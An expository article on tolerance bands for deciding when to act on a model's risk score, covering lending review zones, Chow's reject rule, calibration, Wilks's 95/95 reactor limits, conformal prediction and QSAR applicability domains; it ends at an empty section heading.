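# Tolerance bands for deciding when to trust a model's risk score

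## What a tolerance band is and what it decides

A tolerance band is a set of limits, fixed in advance, that separates the cases in which an organisation acts directly on a model's output from those it sends to a person, another model, a further test or a fallback rule. Lenders, hospitals, fraud teams, chemists, lawyers sorting documents and engineers analysing reactor accidents all use such limits. The term covers several methods that developed in separate fields, and some of them use the word "band" in opposite senses.

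### From a score to a decision

Most of these constructions start from a risk score, a number that a model computes for a case to express how likely a bad or desired outcome is. In lending, for example, a credit score is an estimate of a consumer's risk at one moment, according to *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 manual chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and examines American banks. Suppose a model gives a mortgage applicant a score of 0.07 for default. To act on that score, the lender also needs a decision threshold, the score at which the answer changes. It might approve applicants below 0.10 and refuse those above it. The FDIC says banks choose their thresholds to suit their own appetite for risk.

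A bare threshold can give opposite decisions to applicants scored 0.099 and 0.101, but no credit model is precise enough to justify that. A lender can instead refer doubtful applications to someone who can look further. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the part of the US housing department (HUD) that insures mortgages, uses this approach. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* explains that the FHA's scorecard returns either "Accept" or "Refer". After an "Accept", the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, apart from some listed exceptions. After a "Refer", a human underwriter must review the file. The scorecard cannot return "Deny", and a lender may not accept or deny a mortgage on its assessment alone.

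The trusted region is the set of cases that a lender decides from the automated output without further review. The automated share is the fraction of all cases that fall in this region. Machine-learning papers, including *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), usually call this fraction coverage.

All of this depends on calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. If a score of 0.07 is calibrated, about 7 in 100 applicants with that score default. To check this, the lender needs a calibration set, made up of cases with known outcomes that the modellers kept out of training. People often confuse calibration with good ranking, which is a different property. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, run from 300 to 850 in their classic version and rank consumers by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent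 within 24 months. If a recession doubled every borrower's risk, the ranking would be just as good as before, but a cut-off that used to admit borrowers with a risk of at most 5% would now admit borrowers with a risk of up to 10%.

### Three constructions that share a name

A reference band surrounds the values seen in the calibration set, and the safe cases are those inside it. If the applicants in that set had savings between $0 and $50,000, the lender might trust the score for anyone in that range and refer anyone outside it.

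A score interval gives a lower and an upper value around a single case's score to show how uncertain that score is. The lender trusts the output if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, an applicant with a score of 0.07 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.09 gets automatic approval. Another applicant with the same score but an interval from 0.03 to 0.13 goes to an underwriter.

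A review zone is the range of scores between two thresholds. In the simplest version, described in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026), the system assigns the negative class to scores below the lower threshold and the positive class to scores at or above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. In this kind of band, the scores inside are the doubtful ones.

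"Outside the band" means "refer this case" in a system with a reference band and "no need to refer this case" in a system with a review zone. An illustration in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) of models that can decline to answer, shows both conventions. The model declines cases between the dotted lines where two classes overlap, and cases beyond the dotted line where inputs are unlike any seen before. A programmer who confuses the two conventions will automate the cases that someone meant to have checked. Score intervals follow a third convention, in which the question is whether the *threshold* falls inside the band.

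The FHA uses the word in yet another way. In a notice on the scorecard, it granted lenders "tolerance levels" for the gap between what borrowers report and what their documents confirm. If verified cash reserves are no more than 10% below the reported figure, the lender need not run the score again, because small gaps would rarely change the outcome. For a borrower who reports $20,000, the lender can keep the old score if the documents show $18,500 but has to rescore if they show $17,000. This band is around an input, and it determines whether an existing score is still valid.

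For all their differences, two of the three constructions can collapse into one. Write s for the score, t for the threshold, and suppose that every case gets an interval of the same half-width d, running from s − d to s + d. The interval lies wholly above the threshold when s − d > t and wholly below it when s + d < t. Together those conditions amount to

|s − t| > d.

This is the same rule as a review zone from t − d to t + d. With t = 0.10 and d = 0.03, both refer only the applicants scored from 0.07 to 0.13. A supplier who attaches "plus or minus three points" to every score has therefore added a review zone but no information about individual cases. Intervals add that information when their width varies. Two applicants may both score 0.07, one with a common profile and a narrow interval, the other with a rare profile and a wide one, and no pair of thresholds on the score can treat them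 differently.

### The price of a review

The classic rule for setting the width of a review zone compares the burden of a review with the expected harm from a mistake. It goes back to work on character recognition. Chow (1957) treated recognition as statistical inference, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. Chow (1970) developed the rule and the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections.

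The derivation is short. Let p be the calibrated probability that an applicant will default. A missed case, where the lender approves and the borrower defaults, costs c_FN. A false alarm, where the lender refuses somebody who would have repaid, costs c_FP. A review costs c_R, and correct decisions cost nothing. An automatic approval (the "negative" answer) then costs p × c_FN on average, an automatic refusal (the "positive" answer) costs (1 − p) × c_FP, and a review costs c_R whatever p may be. Approval is no dearer than review when p × c_FN ≤ c_R. Refusal is no dearer than review when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ c_R. Rearranged, with a review zone between the two limits:

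- automate "negative" if p ≤ c_R / c_FN;
- automate "positive" if p ≥ 1 − c_R / c_FP;
- refer everything between.

Suppose a missed case costs the lender 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 2, in any unit. The lower threshold is then 2/100 = 0.02, and the upper threshold is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

| Probability of default | Cost of automatic approval | Cost of automatic refusal | Cost of review | Cheapest |
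|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | approve |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | review |
| 0.30 | 30 | 7 | 2 | review |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 2 | refuse |

The applicant with a score of 0.05 will very probably repay, but the rule still sends the file to a person because a 5% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 5, and reviewing the file costs only 2.

Review does not always save money. A review zone exists only if c_R is below c_FN × c_FP / (c_FN + c_FP), a condition that Hu (2011) gives in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* and credits to earlier work by Pietraszek. In the example, that limit is 1000/110, or about 9.1. The same limit can be derived from the best single threshold when nobody is available to review, which is c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), or 10/110 = 0.091 here. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian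 Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) derives this standard threshold for medical screening. An applicant exactly at the threshold costs the lender 9.1 whichever way the automatic decision goes, and no other applicant costs more under the better decision, so a reviewer who charges more than 9.1 can never save the lender money.

Chow's 1970 version of the rule is simpler because, as Hu notes, it does not distinguish among kinds of error. If either error costs 1 and a review costs c, with c below one half, the zone runs from c to 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives this form for two classes, and adds that when c = 0.2, knowing that p is above 0.8 is enough to decide. Whether p is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. The rule needs good probabilities near the two edges of the zone, but rough ones are enough elsewhere.

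In this equal-cost case the zone is symmetric around 0.5, so it is equivalent to an interval with the same half-width, 0.5 − c, around every score. Muric and Minton reach the same symmetry by starting from the aim of getting as many cases right as possible. Reviewing a case with probability p is then worth the smaller of p and 1 − p. This value is highest at p = 0.5, so limited reviewer time should go to the cases nearest that point.

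When the two errors have different costs, the review zone is no longer symmetric around the threshold. In the lending example, the best single threshold is 0.091, and the review zone extends 0.07 below it and 0.71 above. Suppose a developer reasons that doubt is greatest near the threshold and draws a band of plus or minus 0.07 around it. The lower edge is right, but the upper edge is about 0.16, so an applicant at 0.30 is automatically refused at an expected cost of 7, when a review would have cost 2. Symmetric margins imply a strong claim about costs that the developer probably never meant to make.

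The FHA's arrangement is a limiting case of the same algebra. As the cost of a wrongful refusal grows relative to the cost of a review, 1 − c_R / c_FP approaches 1 and the region of automatic refusals shrinks to nothing. A system that returns only "Accept" or "Refer" behaves as if a wrongful refusal cost vastly more than a review, whatever the actual reasons for the policy.

Few organisations know these costs, which is the obvious objection to the whole approach. Hu accepts that the costs of errors may be known from the application but considers the costs of rejections generally unknown. Ruggieri and Pugnana say that choosing a rejection cost is far from straightforward and depends heavily on context, and they describe two ways to avoid having to choose one. An organisation can set the highest error rate it will accept among automated decisions and automate as many cases as that allows, or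 it can fix the share of cases it automates and make the error rate among them as low as possible. Muric and Minton's method is close to the second, since they start from the number of cases that reviewers can handle.

These are sensible methods, but they still imply a judgment about how bad reviews and errors are relative to each other. For example, if a lender considers both kinds of error equally bad and has just enough staff to review every case scored between 0.3 and 0.7, it is acting as if a review were 0.3 times as bad as an error. If that ratio seems absurd, the lender has too many or too few reviewers.

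### When the score is off

Muric and Minton state openly that the rule assumes perfectly calibrated scores and a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Real reviewers do make mistakes, which make a review cost more than its fee and should narrow the zone. The calibration assumption also fails, but in ways that are harder to notice.

Suppose the thresholds are still 0.02 and 0.80, but at the low end of the scale the true risk is 1.5 times the score. (This ratio cannot hold everywhere, since a score of 0.70 would then mean a risk above 1.) An applicant scored 0.02 has a true risk of 0.03, so automatic approval costs 3 on average and review costs 2, but the system approves anyway. The lower threshold should have been 0.02/1.5, or about 0.013. The system approves everyone scored between 0.013 and 0.02, though reviewing them would cost the lender less. The excess cost is at most 1 unit per applicant,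 but where default is rare, a great many applicants may have scores in that range. The FDIC likewise warns examiners that if applicants at some score are much riskier than the model estimated, the bank can end up with a sizable portfolio of accounts it would never knowingly have taken on. It expects banks to compare actual performance with expected performance regularly.

A model can also be overconfident, giving scores that are too close to 0 or 1. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* gives a small example. In a screening problem where missing a patient is twice as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/3. A group of patients with a true risk of 0.40 should therefore be flagged. An overconfident model that triples the log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) gives them a score of 0.229, which is below the threshold,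 so they are missed. The ordinary threshold of 0.5 would have missed them too, so the overconfidence removes the benefit of using 1/3 for this group, even though the model still ranks every patient in the right order.

Common measures of model quality may not show how costly a model's errors will be under a tolerance band. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers on four cases. Both give the two positive cases 0.6 and 0.9. The first gives the two negative cases 0.2 and 0.7, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Both have an accuracy of 0.75, and both put three of the four positive-negative pairs in the right order. Under the lending rule, the first classifier sends three cases to review and correctly automates one, for a total cost of 6. With the second, the negative case at 0.8 reaches the upper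 threshold, so the lender refuses a good borrower without review. That false alarm and two reviews cost 14. Four invented cases prove little about real models, but they show why accuracy is a poor guide to whether a score can safely be used with a band.

A designer can try to compensate for errors in a score by adjusting the band and leaving the score alone. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This gives the designer more room to compensate, but the thresholds no longer reflect only how bad an error is compared with a rejection. They also partly correct for one model's particular faults, so they have to be worked out again when the model changes.

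### Uncertain cases and unfamiliar ones

Even a score that passes every calibration check can be badly wrong about a particular applicant, because calibration is a property of groups. Suppose 1,000 applicants score 0.01. The true risk is 0.01 for 999 of them and 0.30 for the last, who is of a kind absent from the model's training data. The group's average risk is 0.0103, which no realistic check would distinguish from 0.01. The system approves that last applicant at an expected cost of 30, when a review would have cost 2.

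Such a case can get a very confident score because many models extend the pattern in their training data in a straight line. Suppose a scorecard makes the log-odds of default fall steadily with savings, and was fitted to applicants with up to $50,000. Over that range, the estimated risk drops from 0.10 to 0.02. If somebody types in $500,000, the same line gives a risk of about one in 200 million. No lender has evidence for a figure like that. The entry may be a typing error, or the money may be a loan from a relative. The score depends on how far the case lies from the dividing line between the classes, and a case can be far from both that line and all the training data. A review zone in the middle of the scale will never catch such a case, because its score is near the end of the scale.

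An uncertain case is therefore different from an unfamiliar one. The applicant in the middle of the scale is uncertain because the lender has seen plenty of similar people, some of whom repaid and some of whom did not. Hendrickx and colleagues call a refusal to predict in such a case ambiguity rejection. They say more training data often doesn't help, because the outcome may really vary among people who look identical on paper, or because the chosen type of model is too simple to fit the true pattern. They call a refusal to predict novelty rejection when the case differs too much from anything in the training data. Such a case may come from a situation nobody collected data on, a broken sensor, a deliberate attempt to fool the model, or drift, which is change over time in the cases or in how scores relate to outcomes. More data of the right sort can fix some of these problems.

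Uncertain cases and unfamiliar cases need checks in different places. Uncertainty shows in the model's output, so the check for it has to come after the score. Unfamiliarity depends on the inputs, so a filter can detect it without access to the score. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a healthcare example in which Van der Plas and colleagues added such a filter to a model so that it would give no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. The filter measured how isolated a case is compared with its neighbours. Without the filter, the model could have given those patients scores as clear-cut as any others.

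Some methods aim to catch both kinds at once. Conformal prediction tries each possible label on the new case, measures how strange the case would look with that label compared with earlier cases, and keeps the labels that do not look too strange. With two classes, it can keep one label, both or neither. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) accept the prediction only when exactly one label remains. Suppose the method drops any label whose p-value (the share of cases at least as strange) is 0.05 or less. If an applicant's p-values are 0.40 for "repays" and 0.01 for "defaults", only "repays" remains and the prediction is accepted. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, both labels remain and the prediction is uncertain. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, neither label remains, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count as novelty.

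However, the separation is only as good as the measure of strangeness. If a designer computes strangeness from the model's own score, the applicant with $500,000 looks like an ordinary good borrower, keeps the single label "repays", and goes through. The measure has to use information about the inputs that is missing from the score.

The FHA has a cruder safeguard that does not depend on any such measure. According to an FHA training module, lenders must downgrade an "Accept" to a manual review if the mortgage file contains information that they cannot enter into the scorecard or that the scorecard cannot evaluate. The downgrade applies regardless of the score.

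## Reactor safety analysis: how many cases it takes to set a band

A reference band can catch unfamiliar cases such as the applicant with $500,000, but someone must decide where it ends. The band can be set to the range of values in the calibration set, but a range from ten cases is much weaker evidence than a range from a thousand, and cases can be expensive to collect. Reactor engineers have worked on this problem for decades because each of their cases is a long computer simulation, and they needed to know how few were enough.

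### From worst cases to 95/95

A nuclear plant's operator must show that the emergency cooling system would protect the fuel if the reactor lost its coolant. One key quantity is the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. Under the American rule of 1974, engineers had to use deliberately pessimistic models and inputs, because they still knew little about how such accidents unfold. In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to allow realistic calculations, provided that the results stayed within the limits "with a high level of probability". The rule gave no number. In a guide of the same year the NRC accepted 0.95, but it said very little about the uncertainty that comes from estimating this probability from a finite number of runs. This history comes from Mendizábal Sanz (2024), *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic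 Safety Analysis*, published by Spain's nuclear regulator.

To make a realistic calculation, engineers give each of the most important uncertain inputs a probability distribution. They draw a random value for each of these inputs, run the simulation, and repeat, which produces a random sample of peak temperatures. They don't draw the size and location of the pipe break at random. The rule requires them to look for the worst size and location, so the probability they report is for accidents with that break.

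If the simulation were quick, engineers could run it 100,000 times and read off the 95th percentile. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a paper on methods for licensing reactors, that many runs was impractical, at least historically. Engineers could also fit a faster substitute model to a few runs, but this was laborious and needed more runs with every added input. The German company GRS instead ran the original code a modest number of times and applied a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Mendizábal Sanz dates GRS's first use of it to the late 1980s in one chapter and to about a decade after 1989 in another. As the method spread, regulators began to ask for two explicit numbers, usually 95/95.

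One of these is the content, the share of all possible runs that must lie within the limit. The other is the confidence, the probability that a randomly drawn sample produces a limit with at least that content. Write Y for the peak temperature in a new run and U for the upper limit computed from a sample S. The 95/95 condition is

P_S { P_Y (Y < U) ≥ 0.95 } ≥ 0.95.

The inner probability reflects how much accidents vary, and the outer one reflects chance in which cases were sampled. The plant passes if U is below the regulator's limit.

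### One data set, three intervals

Suppose 50 runs have a mean of 1,000 °C and a standard deviation of 50 °C, and look roughly normal. Three intervals that can be calculated from them have "95%" in their names, but each means something different.

| Interval | Question | Calculation | Result (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | Where is the mean of all possible runs? | 1,000 ± 2.01 × 50/√50 | 986 to 1,014 |
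| Prediction interval | Where will one more run fall? | 1,000 ± 2.01 × 50 × √(1 + 1/50) | 899 to 1,101 |
| Tolerance interval (95/95) | Where do at least 95% of all possible runs fall? | 1,000 ± 2.38 × 50 | 881 to 1,119 |

As the number of runs grows, the confidence interval shrinks to a point, while the prediction and tolerance intervals both approach the middle 95% of the population. A designer who used the confidence interval as a reference band would treat nearly four in five ordinary runs as unusual.

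The multiplier 2.38 is the k factor. If the engineers knew the true mean and standard deviation, k would be 1.96. They have only estimates, and a sample of 50 can easily make the spread look smaller than it is. A standard approximation is

k ≈ 1.96 × √((n − 1)(1 + 1/n) / χ²),

where χ² is the 5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 50 that percentile is 33.9, which gives 2.38. With 10 runs k is 3.38, and with 1,000 it is 2.04. An engineer who used 1.96 with 50 runs would get a band with at least 95% content somewhat less than half the time.

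All of this assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which risk scores rarely do. They cannot fall below 0, and where default is rare, most are close to 0. Suppose 50 past applicants have scores with a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.035. The formula gives a band from −0.052 to 0.114. The lower limit is negative, so it cannot exclude any score, and the applicant with $500,000 and a risk of one in 200 million is treated as ordinary.

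Converting the scores to log-odds first can help. If the log-odds are roughly normal, with a mean of −3.9 and a standard deviation of 1, the band runs from −6.28 to −1.52, which corresponds to scores from 0.0019 to 0.18. The lender would now refer the applicant with the implausibly low score and accept scores between 0.114 and 0.18, which the band built on raw scores excludes.

Skew also lowers the real confidence level. The k factor allows for how much the standard deviation varies between normal samples, but in a skewed sample the standard deviation depends heavily on whether one or two very high values are included. For exponentially distributed scores, the standard deviation varies about twice as much as the formula assumes, and with 50 cases the real confidence is nearer 70% than 95%. Drug manufacturers face the same problem. BioPharm International's *Specification Setting* (2006) recommends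 normal tolerance limits for measurements that are roughly normal, and suggests fitting a Poisson or exponential distribution to residues at very low concentrations.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Wilks found a way to set tolerance limits without knowing the shape of the distribution. The problem came from Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, who wanted such limits for manufactured parts.

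Let q be the true 95th percentile of peak temperature, which nobody knows. Suppose the engineers use the highest of n runs as their upper limit. This limit has less than 95% content only if it lies below q, and that happens only if every run lies below q. Each run does so with probability 0.95, so for independent runs the probability is 0.95^n. For 95% confidence, the engineers need

0.95^n ≤ 0.05.

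With 58 runs the left side is 0.0510, and with 59 it is 0.0485. The simulation therefore needs 59 runs, whether it has five uncertain inputs or fifty. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

A band with two ends needs more runs. Sorted values cut the scale into n + 1 blocks, each with an unknown share of the population. The shares are random, but no block tends to have a larger share than another, and the combined share of any two blocks has the same distribution as that of any other two. Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, gives the general equation for a region that leaves out m blocks:

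confidence = 1 − I_β(n − m + 1, m),

where β is the content and I is the incomplete beta function. An upper limit at the largest value leaves out one block. A band from the smallest value to the largest leaves out two, so it has the same confidence as an upper limit at the *second*-largest value, and that case is easy to work out. The second-largest value lies below q if at most one run lies above q. The engineers therefore need

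0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

The left side is 0.0521 for 92 runs and just under 0.05 for 93.

With only 50 runs, there is 72% confidence that the range from smallest to largest has a content of at least 95%. The confidence is lower because this method drops the normal assumption, which gave 95% confidence from the same 50 runs.

Mendizábal Sanz describes a way to get a two-sided band from 60 runs instead of 93. The engineers choose a centre before they see the sample, for example the result of a run with every input at its nominal value. They then measure how far each of 59 random runs is from this centre and use the largest distance on both sides. The band may be needlessly wide if the centre is badly placed. The ordinary two-sided band can leave out nearly 5% of the population at one end and almost nothing at the other. A stricter kind leaves out at most 2.5% at each end but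 needs 146 runs. The difference could matter to a lender who worries mainly about implausibly low scores.

With only 59 runs, the highest result is usually well above the 95th percentile. For a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true percentile is 1.645. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, report a limit of 2.313 from 59 runs, which is 40.6% too high. That percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. For the temperatures above, the same overshoot in standard deviations would turn 1,082 °C into 1,116 °C, an excess of 3%.

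More runs reduce the overshoot, because the engineers can then discard one or two of the highest values and keep 95/95. Consider a sound design that stays within the regulator's limit in 98% of possible runs:

| Runs | Value used as upper limit | Average content | Chance that the sound design passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | largest | 98.3% | 30% |
| 93 | second largest | 97.9% | 44% |
| 124 | third largest | 97.6% | 55% |

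An operator who does only 59 runs will probably fail to prove that a sound design is sound. Mendizábal Sanz suggests that regulators may see this conservatism as an advantage, but concedes that one could also call it a weakness.

### Conformal limits: right on average

Many machine-learning engineers now set limits by split conformal prediction, which uses the same ordered values. The designer sorts n calibration scores and takes the one at rank

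⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the acceptable share of new cases above the limit and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.05 and 19 calibration scores, the rank is 19, so the limit is the largest score.

The proof requires only exchangeability, the assumption that swapping calibration cases and new cases would not change their joint distribution. If this holds and there are no ties, a new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of ranking highest. With 18 calibration scores, the formula gives a rank of 19. No score has that rank, so the designer has to set the limit at infinity, where it excludes nothing.

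Conformal prediction needs 19 cases where Wilks needs 59 because its guarantee is weaker. Its 5% error rate is an average over every calibration set that the designer might have drawn. When the limit is the largest of 19 scores, its content averages exactly 95% across those sets, but it is below 95% in 38% of them (0.95^19) and below 90% in 14% (0.90^19).

A conformal limit is a prediction limit in the earlier table's terms. With 59 scores, a designer would set a conformal limit at the 57th score and a 95/95 tolerance limit at the 59th. A limit at the 57th has less than 95% content in 43% of calibration sets. Mendizábal Sanz considers the same choice for reactors, between a rule that sets average content and one that sets content and confidence separately, and favours the second because it is nearly always stricter. The difference between the two limits is small in large samples. With 999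 scores, the conformal limit is the 950th and the tolerance limit is about the 961st.

Which calibration cases a lender happens to draw matters a good deal when the set is small. A lender who sets a band in January and applies it to 20,000 people has drawn only once, so an unlucky draw affects all of them. If the lender drew new cases for every applicant, good and bad limits would average out.

### Cases that cannot swap places

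Reactor engineers can make their runs exchangeable because a computer draws the inputs for every run from the same distributions, and each draw is independent for practical purposes. The runs are no longer exchangeable if the engineers draw again when they dislike the result. A design that stays within the limit in only 94% of possible runs has a 2.6% chance of passing with 59 runs, but that chance rises to 23% if the operator tries ten different samples and submits the best.

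Designers who collect their cases from the world have to hope for exchangeability, and two papers from 2026 show how it fails.

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) describes a robot that a small control model drives by default. At each step, a probe reads the model's internal activations and scores the risk that the whole attempt will fail. When the score reaches a threshold, a larger model takes over for a while. Chen set the threshold by the conformal formula with α = 0.10, using early steps from attempts that would not have failed and aiming for false alarms on at most 10% of such steps.

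Chen says there is no clean guarantee for a whole attempt, because successive steps are correlated and the threshold changes as the attempt proceeds. If the arm is in an awkward position at one step, it is probably still in one at the next. A hundred attempts with 20 recorded steps each give 2,000 scores, but if the steps within an attempt are nearly identical, those scores carry little more information than 100 independent ones. Even if the steps were independent, a 10% false-alarm rate at each of 20 steps would produce at least one false alarm in 88% of successful attempts. A designer who wants a guarantee for whole attempts could keep one number from each, such as its highest score, and calibrate on those.

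Averages across kinds of task can also mislead, because a false-alarm rate of 10% overall could be 2% on easy tasks and 18% on hard ones. Chen therefore planned to set a separate threshold for each difficulty level that had enough calibration data, and a shared threshold for the rest.

The threshold was still useful. With it, the robot completed 10.1% of the attempts that the small model alone had failed, compared with 4.6% when the larger model was active for a similar share of steps chosen without the score. This benefit was measured in a controlled comparison with 700 attempts per arm, so the evidence for it does not depend on the conformal theorem.

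The other paper, *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when a limit set on one population is applied to another. It studied models that choose from a fixed list of options, including a fallback such as "Other". The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred the fallback to its best regular option, and had it use the fallback only when that margin exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold with the conformal formula on cases where a regular option was correct, aiming for at most 5% unnecessary fallbacks.

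When calibration and test cases came from the same dataset, nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset stayed within 5% under both equivalent wordings of the fallback rule. Xie and colleagues then applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, for instance between two collections of user requests. Of 48 comparisons, 19 exceeded 5%, and the worst reached 17.4%.

The count of 19 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 48 comparisons reuse the same test texts and so are not separate trials, and because a method that aims for 5% on average will often land a little above 5% by luck. The 17.4% is much harder to explain by luck. Each development set had 128 texts and each test set had several hundred, so chance should typically move the observed rate by about two percentage points, and this rate is about twelve points above the target. The formula was the same before and after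 the transfer, but the new cases were no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

A tolerance interval would have failed as well. Its extra confidence protects against an unlucky sample from one population, but not against a change of population, whether from a transfer or from drift over time. More calibration cases from the old population don't help either. A lender who calibrates on 100,000 mortgages in one country gets a very precise limit for that country, but the limit isn't guaranteed to hold in another.

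### Unusual cases and wrong answers

A 95/95 reference band gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of ordinary cases, meaning those from the calibration population, will fall outside it and go to a reviewer. This limits the reviewers' workload from ordinary cases, but the lender can't infer from it what share of unfamiliar applicants the band will catch.

An upper limit that is too high is a safe mistake for a reactor engineer, because it overstates how close the temperature could come to the regulator's maximum. A lender's reference band that is too wide is a riskier mistake, because it lets more unfamiliar applicants through. To find out how well the band detects such applicants, the lender has to test it on some.

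Xie and colleagues found a similar gap. They gave a model each text in four forms, with the correct regular option present or absent and the fallback rule in one of two wordings. A low rate of unnecessary fallbacks did not ensure that the models used the fallback when they needed it. In the worst combination, the model answered all four forms correctly for only 3.6% of texts.

The band also does not limit the model's errors on the cases inside it. To compute a 95/95 band, a lender needs 93 scores and no information about who repaid. Even if the model were a random-number generator, its scores would have a valid 95/95 band, and nearly all new applicants would fall inside. Similarly, in reactor analysis, 59 runs of a simulation with faulty physics give a valid limit on what that simulation will calculate, and Mendizábal Sanz treats the comparison with real measurements as a separate task. Limiting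 the error rate of automated decisions also requires cases with known outcomes. Lawyers sorting documents get these by having people read a random sample.

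## Chemical property models: testing whether the inputs are familiar

A chemist who predicts toxicity from a molecule's structure needs a reference band around many numbers at once, whereas a reactor engineer's band surrounds only the peak temperature. The chemist's model takes as inputs descriptors calculated from the structure, such as the molecule's weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. Chemists call the model a quantitative structure–activity relationship, or QSAR, and the region where they trust it the applicability domain. They usually draw the domain around the training compounds, because the model was fitted to them.

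### Why regulators ask for a domain

In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on principles for validating these models. Under these principles, a model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, "a defined domain of applicability", suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) turns the principles into checklists for regulators, and its second edition (2024) added a format for reporting results that combine several predictions.

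Regulators need to know a model's applicability domain because even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions for some substances. Some models use a list of structural alerts, which are molecular fragments that chemists associate with harm. If a molecule contains none of them, the model predicts no effect. The output is the same whether the molecule is harmless or contains a dangerous fragment that was missing from the training data. A regulator who cannot distinguish these cases might approve a toxic substance.

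The OECD notes that developers can generally get better performance by narrowing a model's domain, so an accuracy figure means little unless the developer also reports which substances the domain covers. The framework does not prescribe a method for setting the domain's boundaries.

### The Williams plot

One traditional method comes from linear regression. Suppose a toxicologist has 50 training compounds, ten at each whole value of log P from 1 to 5. (Log P measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in fat than in water.) The fitted line is

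toxicity = 0.5 + 0.7 × log P,

on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error s of 0.3.

The leverage of a compound is

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x,

where X has one row for each training compound, containing a 1 for the intercept and then the compound's p descriptors, and x is the same list for the compound in question. With one descriptor, this reduces to 1/n plus the squared distance from the training mean, divided by the sum of those squared distances over the training set. Here that is

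h = 0.02 + (log P − 3)² / 100.

If the linear model is right, the variance of the fitted value at x is h times the variance of the measurement errors. Leverage therefore measures how much the fitted value at x depends on which compounds were in the training set.

The leverages of the training compounds add up to the number of fitted coefficients, p + 1, so their average is (p + 1)/n. The usual warning limit is three times the average, 3(p + 1)/n, which is 0.12 in this example. A compound is inside the domain if its log P lies between about −0.2 and 6.2.

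The Williams plot puts leverage on the horizontal axis and the standardized residual on the vertical. For a training compound, this residual is the measured value minus the predicted one, divided by s√(1 − h). The toxicologist draws a vertical line at the leverage limit and horizontal lines at plus and minus 3.

| Compound | Log P | Leverage | Measured minus predicted | Standardized residual | Position on the plot |
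|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 3 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.7 | inside both limits |
| B (training) | 4 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 3.7 | familiar but badly fitted |
| C (new) | 6 | 0.11 | unknown | none yet | inside the leverage limit |
| D (new) | 7 | 0.18 | unknown | none yet | outside the leverage limit |

Compound B has an ordinary structure and a surprising result. The measurement may be wrong, or the compound may be toxic for a reason that log P does not reflect. A training compound with high leverage and a small residual is harder to interpret, because a compound far from the others pulls the line towards itself, which reduces its own residual.

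We can calculate a new compound's leverage from its structure alone, but we can't calculate its residual until a laboratory measures the compound. The plus-or-minus-3 band is therefore useful for auditing the training data, but it can't help us decide whether to trust the prediction for D. The model predicts 5.4 for D, and D's leverage is 0.18 whatever a laboratory later measures. If the measurement is 5.2, the standardized residual is −0.6, and if it is 3.9, the standardized residual is −4.6. The divisor for a new compound is s√(1 + h), because the compound had no influence on the line.

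The leverage limit is also more arbitrary than it looks. It accepts C, although C's log P is higher than that of any training compound. Nor does it correspond to a fixed content. Leverage is a rescaled Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean after allowing for the spread and correlation of the descriptors. If D is that distance, calculated with variances that divide by n, then h = (1 + D²)/n, and the warning limit is the same as

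D² = 3p + 2.

Adding descriptors has the unintended effect of loosening the limit. For normally distributed descriptors and a large training set, the limit excludes 2.5% of ordinary compounds with one descriptor, about 0.5% with five and about 0.04% with ten.

### What shape is the training data?

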